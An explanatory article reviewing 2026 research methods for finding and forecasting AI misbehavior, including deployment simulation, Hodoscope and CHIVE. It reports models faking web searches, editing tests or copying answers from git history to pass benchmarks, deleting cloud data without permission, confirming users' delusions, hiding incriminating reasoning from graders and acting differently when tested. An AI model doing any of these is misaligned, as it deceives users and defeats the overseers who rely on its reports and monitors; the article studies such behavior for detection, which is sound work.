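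Clusters do worse because membership adds no information to the measurements k-means used to assign patients, and it drops the differences between patients in the same cluster. For the standard normal draws from earlier, the correlation between a number and the half it falls in is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. If an outcome depends linearly on the number, knowing only the half explains $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance that the number explains. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) describes two women near the border between subtypes who have the same values on every clustering variable except body mass index, which is 30.0 for one and 30.5 for the other, but are assigned to different subtypes.

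Types can predict an outcome better than the underlying measurements when the outcome jumps at the border between types, or when there are too few data to fit a good model on the measurements. A team can check for a jump by fitting a model on the continuous measure, allowing for curves, and then seeing whether adding type membership improves the predictions. For the retry type, the continuous measure could be the number of repeated commands. If runs with two repeats fail about as often as runs with one, but runs with three fail much more often, a type that starts at three repeats is a sensible description. If the failure rate rises smoothly with the number of repeats, the count is enough to predict failure without the type.

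In a review of later work, Mori and colleagues found at least 22 studies that reported replicating the subtypes, but many had fixed the number of clusters in advance. Of 18 studies that let the number vary, only seven recovered the four type 2 subtypes, though some of the others lacked the original variables. In one simulation, k-means produced the four subtypes from artificial patients with correlated measurements but no subgroups. The only clinical trial designed to test whether subtypes respond differently to treatment compared two newer drugs in the insulin-deficient and insulin-resistant groups. One drug lowered blood sugar more than the other in both groups, by a similar margin. Patients' starting HbA1c did predict how much they benefited from that drug. The trial lasted six months and did not examine complications, where supporters of the subtypes expect larger differences.

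Mori and colleagues still see a use for the subtypes. One label gives a doctor a rough idea of several risks at once, whereas prediction models usually need a separate version for each outcome. A cluster can also prompt research into causes, and a later study found that patients in the insulin-resistant cluster had more fat in their livers than those in the other clusters. A team that has found the retry type might likewise use it to decide what to investigate, such as whether the agent is reading the error messages.

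## Do types found before release show up in real use?

The tests so far need conversations or runs that have already happened. A company about to release a new model has no conversations between that model and the public, so it has to look for behavior types some other way. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The paper describes a method called deployment simulation, which finds behavior types before release, predicts how often each will occur, and checks the predictions afterwards.

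### How deployment simulation works

Suppose model Y is in use and model X is about to replace it.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new types to their list and freeze a grader prompt for each type. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
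5. After the release, the same graders score X's replies to real users.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how X and a user would influence each other over many turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The simulations start from real conversation openings partly because models often recognize artificial tests and may behave differently in them. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones that way. A behavior type that appears only in conventional tests may therefore be a reaction to being tested, which is less likely for a type found by simulation.

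The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and OpenAI's coding product Codex, so the results mostly apply to ordinary chat.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's rates in 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. OpenAI had been tracking most of the 20 for some time, so the forecasts mainly test whether simulation can predict the rates of known types.

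Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The outcomes therefore could not influence the forecasts, although the final versions came after the release.

They also registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was for GPT-5.2.
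- They would be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison was possible for nine kinds of disallowed content.
- No new type of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

The score for a forecast $p$ depends on how improbable it makes the real result. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, the score is

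$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. On the first hypothesis, simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
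| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Flagged replies per 100,000.*

Simulation caught a threefold increase in lying about tools, which the no-change assumption could not predict, but it did badly on the other two. The p-value of 0.66 means that the study failed to show an overall gain. It is weak evidence that the method adds nothing, because simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption on average if fabricated facts alone had been left out. An earlier version of the analysis had p = 0.20 because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

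Simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

In the best-known result, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts baseline did so in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three releases, and Williams and colleagues made the predictions for two of them retrospectively. Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where it predicted no change because no model had failed on any of the challenging prompts. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10. Simulation still looks better, but the size of its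 advantage is very uncertain with so few cases. Across all 20 categories, including those without a Challenging Prompts baseline, simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some of these behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

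Simulation should be most useful when a rate changes a lot. It came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much. The comparison on large changes also somewhat favors simulation, because the no-change assumption is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of those categories.

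### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is the only type in the study that was new when it appeared in real use, with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, if asked for 15% of 2,340, it might send the multiplication to the browser and then write as if it had looked up the answer.

Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, and their automated audit found the behavior. If OpenAI had run this audit before the release, it would have had a warning. The result is good evidence that the method can find a type nobody had listed. But it is a single case, the behavior was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they tested the audit.

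The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, which bears on the third hypothesis, found no new type. A behavior that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new behavior was that common, which assumes that the audit detects every type with at least 10 cases. Calculator hacking is the only real evidence for this assumption. A team could test it by planting ten examples each of several invented behaviors and counting how many of the behaviors the audit reports.

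The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less encouraging. Simulation put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have expected the behavior to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company had taken an earlier set of forecasts as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely. (It was most confident about the most concerning categories, which calculator hacking probably isn't one of.)

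To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.2 openings}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4 openings}} \times \frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4 openings}}{\text{real rate}}$$

Both rates on openings come from simulation. The first factor therefore reflects only the change in what users were asking, and the second reflects differences between the simulated environment and the real one. (The two can cancel. If one doubles the forecast and the other halves it, the forecast is right by luck.)

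Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed. It makes sense that this would affect calculator hacking, which depends on a browser tool.

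The problem is harder for coding agents, whose actions depend on files and services that change all the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

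OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol and no new types of misaligned behavior. Given the error for GPT-5.4, the absence of calculator hacking is reassuring only if the simulated browser now works like the real one. OpenAI tested its environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error for misaligned behavior was 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI did not compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

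A forecast for coding agents did better. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unauthorized actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring showed increases of similar size when employees used the model for real work. But some of the simulation's openings came from employees' sessions with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting only from the old model's sessions.

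### What a matching rate confirms

The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, so its mistakes can appear in both. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies involve calculator hacking, and the grader also flags 50 harmless replies in which the model did a proper search. The forecast and the measured rate could then match exactly at 60 per 100,000, even though five out of six flags would be wrong.

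OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, so most of them are probably much better than this. But the GPT-5.6 card notes that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision. A match therefore confirms that whatever the grader detects occurs about as often in real use as in simulation. People still have to read a sample of the flagged replies to find out whether the grader detects the behavior the type is named after.

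Many of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a newer model reveals less in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall in both simulation and real use, even if the model is no more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Other evaluations suggest that Astra does respect its limits better, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but the drop in flags may exaggerate it.

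The rate of a behavior also doesn't measure its harm. Calculator hacking could mislead people who trust an answer more because they think it came from a website, or most users may not care where a correct sum came from. To find out, researchers would need to measure an effect on users, such as whether they repeat the false source to someone else.

### The same test with public conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to every conversation. On average, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

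*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use. This is a useful replication because the WildChat openings come from different people and predate these models. The type is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one sample of ChatGPT conversations. However, the match may not extend to other models. Sheahan and Carroll include calculator hacking among the six categories most connected to agents' work, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which rarely involve long tool use.

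Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average prediction error for misaligned behavior on WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll included two more models and found that predictions for concealed uncertainty worsened most. This is expected, because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

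Using WildChat changes the openings but not OpenAI's graders, so the graders' mistakes can still affect both rates. Sheahan and Carroll mention a related problem in a comparison of 15 models from four companies, where the judge was an OpenAI model and may have been "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### User ratings as independent evidence

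Users' own ratings are one kind of evidence that doesn't come from a grader. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used them in a study of conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs or make personal decisions for them. They call this *disempowerment potential* and define three forms:

- Reality distortion, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot.
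- Value judgment distortion, for example when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, for example when a user sends a breakup message that Claude wrote, word for word.

Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form, and on four related factors such as how vulnerable the user seemed. They used clustering only after this rating step. Claude described the behavior in the conversations at each severity level, and k-means grouped the descriptions, as in Clio.

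The broad categories thus came from the researchers' theory, and clustering suggested narrower candidate types within them. In one cluster, Claude confirmed users' stories of being stalked and watched, with phrases like "SMOKING GUN". The clusters also exposed a mistake in the ratings. Authority projection, one of the related factors, was supposed to cover users who treat Claude as a superior, but in some of the conversations users told Claude to call them "Master". The classifier had apparently responded to talk of masters and servants regardless of which role the user took.

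Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. This is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. It also counts a mild rating and a moderate one as agreeing, although most of the study's results depend on the line between those two levels.

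Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Claude also checked conversations rated moderate or severe for signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message they had sent and writing "it wasn't me". It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret a message won't come back to tell Claude. These figures also can't show that the severity ratings predict harm, because Claude did not check conversations with lower ratings.

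Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations in which people had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Arbitrary categories should have had about average ratings, so this is some evidence that these categories carry information about how users respond.

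A high rating isn't evidence for or against harm. A user who believes their neighbors are spying on them may well be pleased when Claude agrees. The cases with signs of actual harm fit this reading. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments. The second result is partly circular, because the signs of harm often include regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is likely to click thumbs down.

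Other differences between the conversations could also explain the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't simply reflect complaints about faulty code. But people who keep talking to Claude for dozens of messages are probably satisfied already, and the study reports no comparison of conversations of similar length. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, either.

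### Who gives feedback

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the rise.

The rise could also come from a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose that in one month people rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about simple mistakes and 20 show disempowerment potential. A better model then makes fewer mistakes, and the complaints fall to 200. If nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations are now out of 600 rated conversations, so their share rises from 2% to 3.3%.

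Sharma and colleagues found that a shift in subjects could not alone explain the rise in disempowerment potential. Personal subjects such as relationships did become more common among the rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also rose within the high-risk subjects. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about their problems, or whether different people were leaving ratings. The rise was also gradual, whereas new models alone should have caused a sudden change.

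Deployment simulation could help here because it keeps the users' side fixed. Researchers could take the same conversation openings from 2024, have older and newer versions of Claude write the next reply, and compare how often each version confirms a delusion. A higher rate for the newer versions could not come from a change in who leaves ratings. But the test would probably miss part of the problem, because a single new reply can't reproduce distortion that grows over many messages. In most of the conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew this way as users built on what Claude had confirmed.

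## Does removing the supposed cause change the behavior?

Giving two models the same conversation openings is a simple intervention, because only the model changes. A team can test a suspected cause of a behavior type in the same way, by changing only that cause. Suppose the team notices that agents tend to repeat a failed command after the software around them has cut off a long error message. A prediction test can show that cut-off messages and retries go together, but long error messages often come from complicated programs, which may lead to retries for other reasons. If the team reruns the same tasks with the full messages, the programs stay as complicated as before. A fall in retries would then suggest that the missing text had caused some of them.

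The team should write down what it expects before the rerun, for example that the share of runs with retries will fall from 30% to below 15%. Otherwise it could treat almost any change as confirmation, including a drop in retries that happens because agents give up sooner.

The test also needs a comparison group in which the retry rate should not change, such as tasks whose error messages were always short enough to fit. If retries become rarer there too, something else must have changed between the two batches, perhaps the model version.

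Finally, the team has to repeat the runs, because an agent can behave differently each time it tries the same task. If the true retry rate is 30% in both versions, the measured rates from 30 runs of each will differ by more than 12 percentage points about a third of the time. With 300 runs of each, the typical difference is about 4 points.

If the retries continue, cut-off messages could still be one of several causes, each of which is enough to produce retries on its own. If the retries stop, the team knows how to prevent them on these tasks, but it doesn't know whether all the runs it grouped together belong to one type.

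### A map of agents' actions

In early 2026, a repair to a benchmark served as this kind of test for a candidate type. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of agent runs. The groups can be different models on the same tasks or one model on different sets of tasks. A model exploiting a loophole should do things that other models don't.

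Hodoscope analyzes single actions, meaning one tool call and its result, rather than whole runs.

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The prompt tells it to leave out names of files and libraries, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE places the summaries on a two-dimensional map.
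3. For each group $g$, Hodoscope estimates the density $\hat f_g(p)$ of the group's actions at every point $p$ on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. With $K$ groups, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

4. The map shows areas with a positive difference in red. A reviewer clicks on points there and reads the original actions.

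t-SNE can show clusters that aren't in the data, but here a person only uses the map to choose what to read first. A bigger concern is that the second line of each summary is GPT-5.2's guess at a motive. Two actions may end up close together because GPT-5.2 guessed the same motive for both.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite a Python library after most of its code has been removed. One red area on the map for MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of commands that read the history in git, the system that stores earlier versions of a project. The benchmark's designers had deleted the code from the current version but left it in the history, where the agent found it and copied it. A simple text rule classified 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions as this kind.

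The runs came from OpenHands, which makes open-source software for coding agents and ranks models on several benchmarks. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that OpenHands fixed the problem by changing the software to download only the latest version of each project, so there is no history to read. OpenHands then reran the evaluations.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
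|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

### Sixteen libraries

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, after rounding. The full benchmark in *Commit0* (2024) has 54 libraries, and solving a whole number of them can't give a score of 18.8%. A smaller version, Commit0-Lite, has 16 libraries. The scores almost certainly come from that version, so MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved libraries to three, and each of the other four models lost two.

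A loss of two libraries can easily be luck. Suppose an agent always solves or always fails ten of the libraries and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other six. If OpenHands ran this agent twice without repairing anything, the second score would be lower by two or more libraries 19% of the time, and by five or more only 0.3% of the time. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which also ran each of its setups once on these 16 libraries, treats the differences it found as only suggesting a direction.

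Zhong and colleagues describe five of the 15 models as affected and don't list scores for the other ten. If OpenHands reran all 15 and these five are the ones whose scores fell, chance alone could explain two or three of the smaller drops. Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that other models also used the history to some degree. That may be right, but the scores alone are weak evidence for it.

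The evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying is much stronger. It stood out on the map before the repair, its loss was too large to be likely by chance, and its runs took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself. MiniMax-M2.1 slowed down by about the same factor, which suggests that it had been copying too. DeepSeek's runs became shorter, which would be unexpected if it had lost a shortcut.

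OpenHands publishes the full record of every run, so it should be possible to find out whether the repair caused the smaller drops. For each library that a model solved before the repair but not after, someone could check whether the earlier run had read the original code. If it hadn't, the repair can't have caused the loss. Models that never looked at the history would also make a good comparison, because their scores should stay about the same over several reruns.

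The repair made copying from the history impossible, so the behavior was bound to disappear. The rerun tested whether the scores had depended on copying, and for MiniMax-M2.5 they clearly had. It is a separate question whether the model would look for the answers elsewhere, such as in an installed copy of the library.

### What a 6- to 23-fold saving measures

Zhong and colleagues also used Hodoscope to look for two known problems. The first was in an early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. The evaluation had left later versions of the code in the git history. The model used the command "git log", which lists this history, in 2% of its actions, and these formed a visible cluster when compared with the actions of four other models. The second problem was cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating.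 Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable ones revealed several ways of cheating, such as editing the tests or adding code that applies only during a test.

The rediscoveries show that the map can make such behavior visible. They are weaker evidence that a reviewer who didn't already know the answer would notice it, particularly on ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create.

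To measure how much effort Hodoscope saved, Zhong and colleagues had it rank the actions for review. They counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first one that matched a simple rule for the known misbehavior.

| Benchmark | Matching actions | First match with Hodoscope | First match in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |
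| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |

The ratios range from 6 to 23. The figures for random reading mostly reflect how common the behavior is. If 17.3% of the actions match, someone reading at random needs about six tries (1/0.173) to find one. The reduction in reading was therefore largest where the behavior was rarest. On ImpossibleBench, most of the reduction came from comparing groups, since a version of Hodoscope that favored dense areas of the map without comparing groups needed 62 actions on average. On Commit0, this simpler version did just as well as the full one.

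The count depends on the reviewer recognizing the first match as misbehavior, which is doubtful for a command as ordinary as reading a project's history. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the command as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the exploit. The count also leaves out the time a reviewer spends on distinctive but harmless clusters.

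Telling a grader about a new type helps some graders but not others. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the prompts of four graders. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest grader, and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4-nano, and it fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest. With the threshold set so that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples made it focus too much on those particular tricks. A team that adds a new type to a grader's prompt should therefore check that the grader still catches the old ones.

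### Editing prompts thousands of times

Most suspected causes are in the prompt, which is much easier to change than a benchmark. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automatically finds odd behavior and tests what causes it.

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognizing the behavior in a single answer. Nobody changes this question afterwards, so it serves as a frozen definition.
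3. An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The model answers each edited version another 30 times, and a separate grader applies the frozen question to every answer.
4. A judge model scores how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so the inputs 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as ending at 9. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min", and the agent suspected that these names caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong answers from 26 out of 30 to 1.

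That edit alone might only mean that any unfamiliar wording makes Gemma read more carefully. But when the agent tried other names, the error persisted with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, and became rare with "multiplier" and "offset", which don't. The error should persist with the first pair if the explanation is right, so this result makes the explanation much more convincing.

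Karvonen and colleagues keep such measured outcomes separate from the written explanations. The drop from 26 to 1 is a measurement that anyone with access to Gemma can repeat. The agent's explanation, that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, is plausible but goes beyond the result. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and base all their evaluations on the measured outcomes.

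They counted an edit as changing a behavior if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They left out edits in between. For a behavior that occurs about half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be luck, even for the best of 15 edits. A finding of no effect is less certain, because an edit with a true effect of 20 points would come out below 15 about a third of the time.

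For the main evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues also removed edits that changed several things at once. They then had another agent redo each edit from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and kept only the edits that worked again. Each check removed roughly a tenth of the cases. An investigation cost about $1.90, excluding compute for the model under study.

CHIVE is less suited to rare behavior. It uses 30 answers per prompt, which is too few to study something like calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did in 35 of every 100,000 replies. Each investigation also covers only one behavior on one prompt. We know from the randomNum case what misled Gemma on that prompt, but testing a type called "misled by variable names" would require making the same edit to many other functions.

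### Tools that read activations

A researcher might hope to predict an edit's effect from the model's activations instead of running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools improve such predictions: an SAE with a written label for each latent, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

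Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, its AUROC was 0.814 from the transcript alone. It did no better with any of three interpretability tools, scoring 0.812 with the SAE, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did considerably worse with two of them. Its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

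The tools sometimes gave useful hints, but they also misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behavior. But xQc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

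The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature that the edit changed, but the transcript given to the predictor already included both. The predictor needed the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, a judge model found only three where the description stated that one caused the other.

In a post on Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for still valuing these tools. The test covers only cases where the tools aren't really necessary, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit. Most of the behaviors it tests are also simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, whereas a model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. The tools also offer evidence about internal states that no other method provides.

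One of the researchers gives an example of the first point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post. Suppose a model refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognized a test, but its output doesn't mention this. The obvious intervention is to make the test more realistic, but a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person is very hard to build. The model's activations may therefore be the best evidence available.

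These are good reasons to keep using the tools, but they don't show that the tools work in the harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive. Their comparison covered only tools that read activations, and excluded steering and other methods that change activations because those are themselves interventions.

### Changing the training data

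A suspected cause can also lie in the training data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train models, often through a *reward model*, which learns to predict which answer people will prefer.

Movva and colleagues embedded both answers in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a small SAE with 32 latents on the differences. About four latents were active for any given pair. A language model described each latent from five pairs, and a second model checked the description on 300 new pairs. They then estimated how much each latent changed an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for the difference in length.

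On LMArena, a website where the public votes on pairs of answers, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests did worse by 14 points. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting votes about refusals.

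These features are candidate types of human preference, but the evidence so far is only correlational. Movva and colleagues then intervened by relabeling the harmful LMArena examples where people had voted against a refusal. Training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, without lowering overall performance.

The improvement in safety is unsurprising, since the new labels train the model to prefer refusals in exactly these cases. The size of the gain and the lack of any overall loss in performance are more informative, because they suggest that the feature picked out a limited set of harmful votes. Relabeling the same number of other examples at random would be a useful comparison. If that improved safety too, the feature would explain less of the gain.

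The intervention also can't show why people voted as they did. They may have disliked being refused, or the refusals they saw may also have been unhelpful in other ways. Movva and colleagues note that they can't be sure the features cause people's preferences, but that a model can learn a feature from the votes either way. Relabeling tests what a model learns from the votes, which is what someone cleaning the data needs to know.

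### Repeated runs are not an intervention

Some studies make causal claims without changing the supposed cause. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that capable agents often fail because they drift away from the usual way of solving a task. He used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For each task, he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. He then measured the Jaccard overlap between this list and the tools used in each run.

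In 515 cases, the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. Lee could compute the overlap for 488 of them, and on average it was 0.06 higher in the successful runs. Because the comparison holds the model and the task fixed, task difficulty can't explain the gap. This is an advantage over most of the failure predictors in the task-difficulty study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

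Lee calls the result causal because the runs differ only through random sampling. But sampling affects everything about a run, including how the agent reads a file, what plan it makes and which tools it calls. Suppose an agent misreads a spreadsheet in one of its three attempts. It gets confusing results, tries several unusual tools to find out what went wrong, and fails. The misreading caused both the unusual tool calls and the failure, so preventing those calls wouldn't have saved the run.

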